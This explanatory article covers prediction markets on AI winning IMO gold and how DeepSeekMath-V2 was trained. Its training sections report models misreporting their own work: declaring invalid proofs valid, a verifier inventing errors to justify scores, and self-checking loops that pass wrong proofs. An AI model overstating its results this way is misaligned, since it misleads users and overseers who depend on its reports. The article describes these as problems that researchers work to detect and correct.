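# Manifold markets on an open-weight model reaching IMO gold-medal level

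## What the Manifold markets asked

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, and AI researchers have treated a gold medal there as a goal for AI since about 2019. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. Between 2022 and 2026, several of these questions were about whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the IMO or earn a perfect score. They differed in how much access outsiders needed to have to the winning model. This difference mattered in July 2025, when nobody outside the developers could use the first systems to reach gold.

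### The contest and its moving cutoff

Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper lasts four and a half hours and has three problems worth up to 7 points each, so a perfect score is 42. The IMO's *Regulations* call for gold, silver and bronze medals in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. No more than half the contestants may get a medal unless two thirds of the jury, which consists of the national team leaders and a chair, vote for more.

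The jury sets the medal boundaries after marking, so nobody knows the gold cutoff in advance. Since 2015, the jury has voted on medal counts with the corresponding scores hidden, to make self-interested voting less likely, according to Myers's *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026). As a result, the cutoff varies a good deal. Manifold's *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* lists cutoffs from 24 points in 2021 to 35 in 2025, with 29 in 2024. The 2026 cutoff was also 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

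A difference of a few points in the gold cutoff can change what an AI has to do. A score of 35 means five complete solutions. A score of 29 can mean four complete solutions and one point of partial credit, which is how one member of the British team won gold in 2026. Some of the rules described below gave an AI no partial credit, so its score could only be a multiple of 7. In a year with a cutoff of 29, it would need a fifth complete solution, while a human could win gold with four and one extra point.

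### Open-weight, publicly available and closed models

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. The public can use many closed models through an app or a programming interface (API), but others are never released. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems that scored 35 points at IMO 2025 (Dawn, 2025) were unreleased at the time. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that November, has downloadable weights. People often write "open-source" when they mean "open-weight", as one of the market creators did in his title.

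### How a bet works

New users start with 1,000 units of a play currency called mana (Ṁ), which they cannot turn into cash. In a yes-or-no market, they buy YES or NO shares, and each share on the correct side pays Ṁ1, according to Manifold's *FAQ*. A YES share ends up worth either Ṁ1 or nothing, so a price of Ṁ0.40 means traders collectively put the chance of YES at 40%.

Suppose a market stands at 40% and a trader thinks the true chance is 50%. The trader spends Ṁ40 on 100 YES shares. If the market settles as YES, the shares pay Ṁ100, a profit of Ṁ60; if it settles as NO, the Ṁ40 is gone. By the trader's own estimate the bet is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = Ṁ10. Someone who thinks 40% is too high can pay Ṁ60 for 100 NO shares instead. (This ignores the effect of the purchase itself. A large order pushes the price towards the buyer's view, and the later shares cost more.)

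The user who created a market normally decides how it settles, which Manifold calls resolution. James, one of the site's founders, admitted in the launch post that a creator could be dishonest or make a call that traders dislike, but he defended the arrangement because it let people ask questions with no objective answer. Moderators can now overturn a bad resolution, and they or Manifold's staff can cancel a market as "N/A", which returns everyone's mana.

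Creators can also clarify their rules after trading has begun. Manifold has an AI tool that turns a creator's comments into updates to the market's description, as Manifold's *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update* explains. So a trader bets partly on the event and partly on how the creator will interpret the rules, which may have been expanded since the trader bought in.

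### Where the openness condition came from

People were asking for an open model before Manifold existed. In September 2019, Leonardo de Moura (2019) posted a link in the chat thread *IMO Grand Challenge* to a proposed competition built around Lean, the programming language he had created for writing proofs that a computer can check. Under its rules, an AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and return a proof that Lean could verify within ten minutes. The AI would have the same time limit as human contestants and no limit on computing power, but it could not use the internet or receive partial credit. It also had to be open-source, public before the first day of the contest, and easy to reproduce.

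The organisers labelled these rules a preliminary proposal. The goal looked remote at the time. De Moura told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that Lean would probably score zero if it entered that year.

Early release helps a judge because outsiders can rerun the model to see whether it produces the proofs, and they know that nobody trained it on problems that were still secret when it came out. Some of the people involved also valued the condition for its own sake. When a participant suggested in July 2025 that the organisers might relax it, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard refused, replying in Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025) that the intent had "absolutely" been to demand both open-source methods and theorem provers such as Lean.

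Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source requirement years earlier. He and Paul Christiano, both researchers on the risks of advanced AI, had been looking for a prediction on which they differed, and in November 2021 they settled on the IMO. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave a probability of less than 8% that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. When Yudkowsky noticed the open-source requirement, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the proposition false even if the technology existed, and he restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

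Christiano scored the two forecasts in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them. If Yudkowsky's forecast was exactly 16% and Christiano's was 8%, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit from a gold medal, while Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if there was no gold. Christiano didn't think the question tested much of their deeper disagreement, but he said a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

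Prices in other forecasts suggest that Yudkowsky's worry was reasonable. A real-money market on Polymarket asked whether "any AI" would win gold by the end of 2025. But its rules, as displayed on the data site Struct, named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the sources for resolving the question. The AIMO Prize is a fund whose $5 million top award goes to the first "publicly-shared" model capable of gold, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute. A commenter on one of the Manifold markets noticed that real-money markets stood near 30% while Manifold stood near 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI. That is probably right, although the Polymarket question also required a prize committee to declare a winner in time.

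### Christiano's ruling on what would count

Austin, another of Manifold's founders, turned the forecasts into a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, with a deadline of the end of 2025. It would resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The outcome therefore depended on what the two men had meant in a 2021 conversation, and by the winter of 2024–25 traders were arguing about it.

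The dispute began with OpenAI's new reasoning models. One trader, AdamK, wanted o3-mini run on the 2024 problems immediately, and argued that a gold score should count if OpenAI could confirm that the model had not been trained on them. Eric Neyman, who had bet Ṁ10,000 on NO, pointed to the words "built before the IMO". A third trader explained that this wording mattered because a model trained after a contest may have both the questions and the answers in its training data, and could easily recite the answers. Christiano sided with Neyman, and by the end of January 2025 he had written in the Manifold comments that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

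He set out the details in a longer comment before that contest began. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, meaning that the developers had written the software, the computer cluster was physically in place, and someone had chosen which software and parameters to use. The developers could not adjust anything after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report only the best, though the system itself could draft many proofs and choose one to submit. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Proofs could be in ordinary language or in a formal one, and only complete solutions scored.

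Christiano's old estimate explains the strictness about partial credit and timing. He had mainly feared that a conventional theorem prover would get lucky in a year when the gold cutoff was 28 or lower, by solving four problems of the kinds that suit machines. He estimated that such problems would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

Christiano did not require the model to be open, or even available. He relied on timing and the developers' word, whereas the Grand Challenge relied on public release. If an attempt took place within a week of the contest, and nothing suggested that the developers had tinkered after a failure, he would give them the benefit of the doubt. Christiano also wrote that he would not love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on an attempt made later in 2025, but that it would not be crazy and the market would probably resolve YES.

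### Five other sets of rules

The user jack wanted clearer rules than Austin's. His rules for *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* allowed any AI system, open or closed, that had not seen the problems before the test, and set no deadline for finishing it. Results had to appear within a month of the contest, which limited the time for solutions to leak into training data. Traders objected that a company could try many variants after reading the problems and publish the one that worked. jack agreed that this was possible, but answered that most models are closed and might never be published, and that without an open-model requirement nobody could verify when a system had been finalised. He also wanted rules loose enough to have recognised Google DeepMind's 2024 silver-level result if it had met the time limit.

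Lovre instead used an access requirement to keep information about the problems from reaching the model. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025) required that some people unaffiliated with the developer had been able to run the model. In February 2025 Lovre clarified that outside safety testing of the kind OpenAI had arranged for o3-mini would be enough, but an internal tool such as Google's AlphaProof would not qualify.

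RichBran's condition sounds similar but is looser in one respect. In Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal performance*, a model counted as "published" if it was publicly available or if its makers had described it in detail in a public paper, so a closed system could count. RichBran's rules left unclear whether the scaffold (the prompts, loops and tools placed around a model) also had to predate the contest, and traders were soon arguing about an old model in a new scaffold.

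JacobPfau's Manifold market *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?* required a large language model (LLM) that outsiders could query, but it "need not be open-weights". He accepted any scaffold and any past IMO, so a model released months after the contest could qualify, provided that the developers said the problems were not in the training set or a third party produced compelling evidence of this. The time limit was nine hours for all six problems together. A trader complained that this let an AI move time from one day's paper to the other, but JacobPfau kept the limit because he feared that a very exact rule would describe a test that nobody ever ran. He wanted to exclude a company using absurd amounts of computing power on the problems for publicity.

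The Manifold user Bayesian set a higher threshold of 42 points in the market *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* In August 2025, its one-line description required the model to get all questions right and receive all points, and only the title mentioned openness. By February 2026, the market had fuller rules, which required the model to be open-weight but allowed its scaffold to stay private.

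| Creator and title | Access required | When the model must exist | Time limit | Contamination rule | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* | None | Before 15 July 2025 | 4.5 hours a day | No changes after seeing the problems | End of 2025 | Manifold, once Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success |
| jack, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* | None | No date | 4.5 hours a day | No sight of the problems before the test; no internet | Report by 20 August 2025 | jack, from reliable publications |
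| Lovre, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* | Some outsiders able to run it | Before IMO 2025 | None of its own | No separate rule; early access serves as the safeguard | None stated | Lovre, following Austin's market where possible |
| RichBran, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal performance* | Publicly available, or described in detail in a paper | Before IMO 2025 | 4.5 hours a day, or "equivalent performance" later | No separate rule | Claim by 1 September 2025 | RichBran, from developers, reputable sources or papers |
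| JacobPfau, *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?* | Outsiders can query it | Before 2026 | 9 hours for six problems | Problems absent from training data, by the developers' claim or outside evidence; no internet | End of 2025 | JacobPfau |
| Bayesian, *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* | Open weights; scaffold may be private | No date | Same as for humans | No internet; no rule on training data | Trading closes 31 July 2026 | Bayesian |

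### Open weights and gold together

Manifold seems never to have had a market that required exactly an open-weight model and a gold score. The closest were JacobPfau's, which either an open-weight model or a closed model with an API could satisfy, and Bayesian's, which required open weights and a perfect score. Metaculus did have a question on the combination, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, which opened in March 2021. At one point the median answer of its 284 participants was April 2026.

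Bayesian also ran *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2026?*, a Manifold market without the open-weight condition. In about February 2026, traders put the chance of a perfect score at 62% for any AI model and 40% for an open-weight model. Since a perfect score by an open-weight model would also be a perfect score by an AI, the ratio of the two implies a chance of about 65% that an open-weight model would achieve one if any AI did.

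## The closed-model golds of July 2025 and the markets they settled

Students sat the 2025 IMO on Australia's Sunshine Coast on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of 42 points on the same problems, the cutoff for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and scored zero on problem 6. Neither system was available to the public, which ruled them out for Lovre's market but not for jack's and Austin's, which accepted any AI.

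### Two scores of 35

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduced the announcement by Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI. The model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools or internet access. According to a longer excerpt of Wei's text in the discussion thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently for OpenAI, then all had to agree on the score. The model submitted no solution to problem 6. Wei said that OpenAI had used no method specific to the contest. He credited general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more test-time compute (computation spent while answering).

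In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result from Deep Think, a Gemini mode that explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. It too worked from the official statements in ordinary language, within 4.5 hours a session and without tools. Willison noted that Google also gave the model a collection of high-quality solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on tackling IMO questions. A year earlier, people had translated the problems into formal language for Google's silver-level systems, which spent up to three days on some of them.

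Google's and OpenAI's results differed mainly in how they were graded. The IMO coordinators who mark the students' scripts also marked Google's. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered, while OpenAI evaluated its model itself. OpenAI's score was exactly on the cutoff, so it would have missed the gold with one point fewer, and a sceptic in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* suspected that a fairer panel might have deducted that point. OpenAI did publish the proofs, so mathematicians could look for errors.

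Neither company disclosed how much computing power it had used. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such details can change a result enormously. A team leader could report a much better score by having six students work on the same problem and submitting only the best script, or hide a bad score by withdrawing a failing team. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the developers had not disclosed in advance.

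Neither company released its system to the public immediately. Wei wrote that OpenAI did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Google promised a version to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers of its most expensive plan. Deep Think reached the Gemini app in August, but in a mid-September post on Google's blog, Breuer (2025) still called the subscribers' model a "lightweight version". In Google's own tests, that version performed at bronze level on the 2025 problems.

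Two other companies reported comparable results with systems that write proofs in Lean. Harmonic, a startup, announced on 28 July that its Aristotle model had solved five problems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also eventually proved five, but IMO officials certified only a silver-medal score for it.

### What the public could run

MathArena, a project that tests released models on new competitions, ran several of them on the 2025 problems within days. For each answer, a model wrote 32 drafts, compared them in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. MathArena repeated this four times per problem, and human judges marked the proofs on the IMO's 7-point scale. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 13 points, or 31%, below the cutoffs of 35 for gold and 19 for bronze. xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%.

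On 21 July, the day of Google's announcement, Huang and Yang (2025) claimed in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that the model could do far better than this. Using a scaffold, they got solutions to five of the six problems from the released model. The model wrote a solution and tried to improve it. The same model was then prompted to act as a strict examiner and list the errors, and it revised its proof in response. The loop continued until a proof had passed several examinations in a row or the scaffold discarded it.

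This kind of loop suits a model that sometimes finds the right idea but often writes a flawed proof. The loop requires many attempts and a decent ability to spot mistakes, but no new mathematical knowledge.

However, according to the paper's footnotes, Huang and Yang had given the model hints, suggesting induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. Both are standard methods that any contestant would consider, and a system with enough computing power could try each in turn. But being told which method to use saves a contestant a good deal of time, and the person giving the hint may have chosen it after seeing a solution.

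Traders in RichBran's market argued about whether this counted, since Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly predated the contest. One objected to the hints and the lack of a stated time limit, and thought the result should be disqualified anyway because the scaffold was first published after the contest. He admitted he was "not a disinterested party". Bayesian, who later ran the market on open-weight models, was inclined to agree but unsure. The price had been 12% when the market had nine traders and was 5% during this argument.

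### The fall in prices before the contest

Traders had grown less confident as the contest approached. Austin's market stood at around 85% in the winter, after OpenAI's o3 had given people a second possible route to gold to bet on, alongside Google's AlphaProof. By the eve of OpenAI's announcement it had fallen to about 40%, according to a commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. jack's Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, also fell, from 77% with 52 traders to 69% with 142, 52% with 216 and 38% with 318.

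Part of the decline came from a test on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the proof contest that helps select the American team. In March, researchers found that leading language models scored below 5% on it. The trader pietrokc thought this should greatly change the views of AI enthusiasts on Manifold. Others replied that Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% soon afterwards, and that the markets were not limited to language models. Bayesian attributed the low scores to developers training these models mostly on problems with short answers, where a model can earn full reward by taking a shortcut to the right number. He thought systems like AlphaProof were the most likely to succeed at proofs.

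Little had been heard of AlphaProof since its silver-level result in July 2024, when it failed on combinatorics. Traders in Manifold's comments wondered whether the organisers would pick problems that were awkward for machines, and whether the big companies would make a serious attempt. The bets on gold rested largely on a formal system, but the first systems to reach gold in July were language models writing ordinary prose.

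A price of 40% may have been a reasonable forecast. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while problem 6 was much harder than anything they had solved. On this view, the gold depended heavily on which problems the jury chose. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hardest, but this one was unusually easy, and a commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* put the chance of a problem 3 that easy at 8%. Still, the markets probably underrated the companies. A forecast quoted in the same thread had given AlphaProof alone a 70% chance of gold because the problems might turn out to be easy.

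### How the creators' rules applied

The news left little doubt that jack's market should resolve YES under its rules. Both developers reported their scores within days, a month before his deadline, and said their systems had kept to the students' time limit without internet access. The creator of a smaller Manifold market covering several subjects, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, settled its mathematics option as YES.

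Austin's market had looked more troublesome because it required Christiano or Yudkowsky to acknowledge success. pietrokc thought this rule was biased towards YES, since one acknowledgement was enough. He feared that a company would wait until December, claim to have filtered the 2025 problems out of its training data, and persuade one of the two men. Yudkowsky had told traders only that he expected to work out with Christiano how their disagreement had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up.

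The July results avoided most of this trouble by coming so early. They also fitted the terms that Christiano had posted on Manifold. He expected companies to grade their own attempts and would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible, and he was not interested in quibbling over 6 points versus 7. OpenAI's private grading was therefore no obstacle, and Google's result did not depend on it. (Christiano's separate forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, survived, because both systems failed on problem 6.)

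The market evidently settled as YES. A user in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* who had bet on gold at about 20% reported a profit of Ṁ106 and 537th place among the market's top traders, a ranking Manifold displays on settled markets.

Some archived pages seem to contradict this, because they show Austin's question as "resolved Dec 9" as N/A. That date must be in December 2024. The pages list zero traders, but the comments below them are from people still betting on the question in early 2025. The cancelled version was probably a duplicate that Manifold had opened in sweepcash, a second currency that users could redeem for real money. The cancellation did not affect the mana market, which had about 2,900 traders and was still open at 45% some months later.

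Lovre settled his market as NO on 29 July. He pointed to MathArena's evaluation, in which no publicly accessible model came close to gold, and called the answer clear. A trader, placebo_username, asked why Huang and Yang's paper did not count and whether people should have time to try clever prompts on the older models.

Lovre rejected the paper because of the hints and because, by his account, one solution had been sampled 20 times. His larger objection applied to any attempt made after the contest. He wrote on Manifold, only half joking, that he could make a model solve all six problems with a prompt that gave it the solutions and asked it to repeat them. Researchers who know the answers can steer a model without meaning to, by trying several prompts and keeping the one that works. Each choice passes a little information about the solution to the model, even if the final prompt looks general.

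He offered to admit his error and pay every YES bettor twice what they would have won if somebody found a prompt that took an existing model to gold on the 2025 problems and then, unchanged, took the same model to gold or nearly so on the 2026 problems. The 2026 problems did not exist yet, so nobody could have tuned a prompt to them.

This is a good argument against accepting the paper as it stood, but a less convincing reason to close the market 13 days after the second exam. Lovre's question was whether members of the public would be able to get gold-level solutions from a model "once the problems are posted online", and he had set no deadline. He had also promised to seek community consensus if it was unclear whether a solution counted, but he resolved the market first and debated the paper afterwards. Huang and Yang later reported five solved problems from each of three models, including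 Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 31.6% for Gemini when it only chose the best of 32 drafts. This weakens Lovre's claim that prompting alone rarely closes such a large gap, but leaked information is still a problem because the solutions had been public throughout.

RichBran's rules were more favourable to a late attempt because they accepted "equivalent performance" on the problems after their release. They also required somebody to claim the feat by 1 September, which Huang and Yang had done. Whether the claim succeeded depended on the hints and the new scaffold. The market stood at 5%, so traders expected it to resolve NO.

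### The real-money markets

Polymarket's question on AI gold in 2025 attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in trading. Long after July, its YES shares still traded at 0.1 to 0.3 cents. One buyer paid $99.90 for 100 NO shares, which would earn a profit of ten cents if the market resolved NO.

These traders knew about the golds, but only a win declared by the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize could settle the question as YES. OpenAI and Google had kept their models private, so neither qualified for either award. The IMO's certification of Google's score did not count because the question did not name the IMO as a source. No winner was declared by the end of the year, so under the rules the answer was NO.

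Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* worked much the same way. It relied on the Grand Challenge committee and on XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. Its YES shares cost about 30 cents in spring 2025, in line with the real-money price that had puzzled traders on Manifold.

Polymarket used the same two sources for *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, which opened in November 2025. The market was trading at 15% in 2026, after AI systems had earned perfect scores on that year's problems.

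## DeepSeekMath-V2 and its claim to gold-level performance

On 27 November 2025, four months after the closed models scored 35 points, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The model has 685 billion parameters, takes up 689 GB and carries the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (2025). The licence lets anyone use and modify the model, even commercially. Few people own hardware powerful enough to run it, but a university or company can rent some.

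The accompanying paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025), claimed a gold-level score on the IMO 2025 problems and described the model's training. The model is based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, an experimental version of the company's general-purpose language model, and writes its proofs in ordinary language. The Decoder noted in *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* that the paper mentions no calculators, code interpreters or other external tools.

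### Why correct answers are not enough

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to mathematics by rewarding a final answer that matches the known one. This has worked very well for contests such as the AIME, an American exam on which every answer is a whole number.

Rewarding correct final answers works less well for proofs. If a problem asks for the largest possible value of some quantity, a model can try a few small cases, guess 12, and earn the same reward as a model that proved 12 was the maximum. Other olympiad problems state the result and ask only for a proof, so there is no final answer to check. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then declared them valid. These false declarations are especially harmful in a scaffold like Huang and Yang's, which relies on the model to find its own mistakes.

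### Training a verifier

DeepSeek's solution was to train a model to grade proofs and use its grades as rewards. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website with a large archive of contest mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematics experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

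The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and produces a list of flaws and a score. If its score is s′ and the experts' score is s, the verifier earns

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by R_format, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the experts scored 0.5 therefore earns 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier can give a bad proof the correct low score while inventing the errors that supposedly justify it. To close the loophole, experts rated a sample of the verifier's critiques, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained a "meta-verifier" to produce such ratings. The rating of a critique, R_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

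R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the ratings, so the improvement may come partly from adapting to its quirks.

The meta-verifier also checks only whether the errors a critique reports are real. Its instructions tell it to accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. DeepSeek relied on the score reward during training and many repeated checks afterwards to guard against missed errors.

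### Training the generator

DeepSeek then trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment too:

R = R_format(Y, Z) × (α × R_Y + β × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z)

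Here Y is the proof and Z is the generator's written assessment of it. R_Y, also written s, is the verifier's score for the proof, and s′ is the score the generator gives its own proof. R_meta(Z) is a rating of the criticisms in the assessment, and R_format(Y, Z) is 1 if both parts have the required layout. The weights are α = 0.76 and β = 0.24.

Suppose the verifier scores a proof at 0.5 because it has a small gap. If the generator describes the gap accurately and also scores the proof at 0.5, R_Z is 1 and the total reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If the generator reports no flaws and scores the proof at 1, R_score falls to 0.5. Even with R_meta at 1, the total is then 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. DeepSeek's training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards, so a difference of this size is enough to change the model's behaviour.

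If a proof is completely wrong, the generator earns 0.24 for saying so and nothing for claiming the proof is correct. A correct proof earns at least 0.76 even with a worthless self-assessment, so the generator still gets a much higher reward for a correct proof than for accurately assessing a wrong one.

It is unclear how much the extra reward contributed. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward design for an NVIDIA model, but they set α to 1 and β to 0, which removed the extra reward. Their generator still improved rapidly. However, their system used other copies of the model to check its proofs, so it had less need for a generator that could judge itself.

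### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Experts are slow at labelling such proofs, so DeepSeek automated the work:

1. The verifier writes n independent critiques of a new proof.
2. If a critique reports a flaw, the model checks that critique m times. The critique counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
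3. If at least k valid critiques give the proof the lowest score that any critique gave it, that score becomes the label. If no reported flaw survives checking, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This process works because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, though they give no rate of agreement. One risk is that if the verifier consistently misses some kind of error, the process will label proofs containing it as correct, and the next verifier will be trained on those labels.

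DeepSeek alternated between the two jobs, starting each generator from the latest verifier's weights. The published model performs both.

### The search and its cost

The model can output only about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, which is often too little for a hard olympiad problem. For the contest results, DeepSeek therefore ran a large search on each problem. It began with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each. Each later round paired each of the 64 proofs with the highest average scores with eight of its checks, with priority given to those that reported flaws. The model wrote a revised proof for each pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

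The opening round takes 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,160 model calls. A later round produces 64 × 8 = 512 new proofs. If each of these proofs also gets 64 checks, the round takes 512 + 512 × 64 = 33,280 calls. With 16 such rounds, one problem can take up to 4,160 + 16 × 33,280 = 536,640 calls.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower limit of about 64,000 calls and 8 billion tokens per problem, at an estimated cost of $3,000. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, by a second NVIDIA team (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports different default settings for DeepSeek's search, with 128 proofs, 64 checks of each and up to eight rounds. If every round has 128 proofs, that makes 8 × (128 + 128 × 64) = 66,560 calls, so Dang and colleagues may have used these settings. At their price per call, the half-million calls implied by DeepSeek's paper would cost about $25,000. All of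 these figures are upper limits, and an easy problem can finish after the first 4,160 calls.

Running 64 checks is useful if each has a small chance of catching a subtle error. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But the checks all come from the same model, so a flaw that the model cannot detect will pass all 64.

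Dang and colleagues call the resulting trap a "cognitive well", in which a model keeps revising a wrong proof until neither the solver nor the grader detects an error. They cite an evaluation of Huang and Yang's scaffold. For 28 of 30 hard problems, the scaffold produced a solution that its own grader passed five times with full marks, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek uses 64 checks because of this problem.

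### The scores

| Test | DeepSeekMath-V2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, 35 of 42 points | Gold cutoff: 35 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit on another, 73.8% of the points | Gold level, according to DeepSeek |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved and minor errors in the other, 118 of 120 points | Best human score: 90 |
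| IMO-ProofBench, basic | 99.0% | Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version): 89.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced | 61.9% | Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version): 65.7% |

DeepSeekMath-V2's five complete IMO solutions were worth exactly the gold cutoff, so losing one point for an unjustified step would have meant silver. The closed models had no margin either.

IMO-ProofBench gives a better idea of how reliably the systems reach gold level. Google DeepMind researchers compiled its 60 problems, and the 30 in the advanced set imitate complete IMO papers. DeepSeekMath-V2's score of 61.9% on that set corresponds to about 26 points out of 42, and Deep Think's 65.7% to between 27 and 28. Both averages are below the gold cutoffs in 2025 and 2026. It seems both systems could win gold in a year with five manageable problems but would often miss it otherwise.

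### Grading and running time

Shao and colleagues describe the people who graded the contest proofs only as "mathematical experts", without naming them or mentioning any involvement by the IMO's coordinators. The claim to gold was therefore self-graded, like OpenAI's. DeepSeek's own experts also graded its ProofBench answers, following the benchmark's guidelines. DeepSeek has published solutions, so outsiders can look for mistakes. NVIDIA links to a set of its IMO 2025 submissions from a page about a later DeepSeek model.

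The paper doesn't give running times or the number of chips the search used, so a reader cannot tell whether DeepSeek kept to the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours a day. It could have done so with enough hardware, because the proofs within a round can run in parallel. Moshkov and colleagues used a similar but smaller search at IMO 2026, which finalised each of its six submissions within 100 minutes of the start of that day's session. The six problems took about 4,800 GPU-hours and 2.3 billion tokens in total. Dang and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's search could use more than three times that many tokens on a single problem.

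### Could the model have seen the solutions?

Contamination, meaning that the test problems or their solutions were in the training data, is possible for the IMO, the China Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. DeepSeek was testing V3.2-Exp in September 2025 (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2*). The IMO problems had then been public for two months, with many solutions online, and the other two contests' problems had been public even longer. Shao and colleagues took their 17,503 training problems from a website whose users discuss each year's IMO, and they favoured olympiad problems. They give no cutoff date for this collection and describe no step for removing the test problems.

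The model's failure on problem 6 is some evidence that it was not just reciting, since that problem's solution was as easy to find online as those to the other five. This evidence is weak, because a model might absorb a short solution and still fail to reconstruct a long one. The ProofBench results are more persuasive. Dang and colleagues consider its advanced set relatively free of contamination, and on that set DeepSeekMath-V2 came within four percentage points of a system that had earned 35 points on new problems. The model was probably about as good as its IMO score suggested, but this doesn't establish that it would have scored 35 in July without having seen the problems.

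### DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale

In early December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, a general-purpose model, and a variant called V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning tasks, penalised long answers less, and added the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2. Liu and colleagues reported that Speciale matched DeepSeekMath-V2's result on IMO 2025, with full marks on problems 1 to 5 and zero on problem 6. Speciale also scored 102 of 126 points on the 2025 China Mathematical Olympiad.

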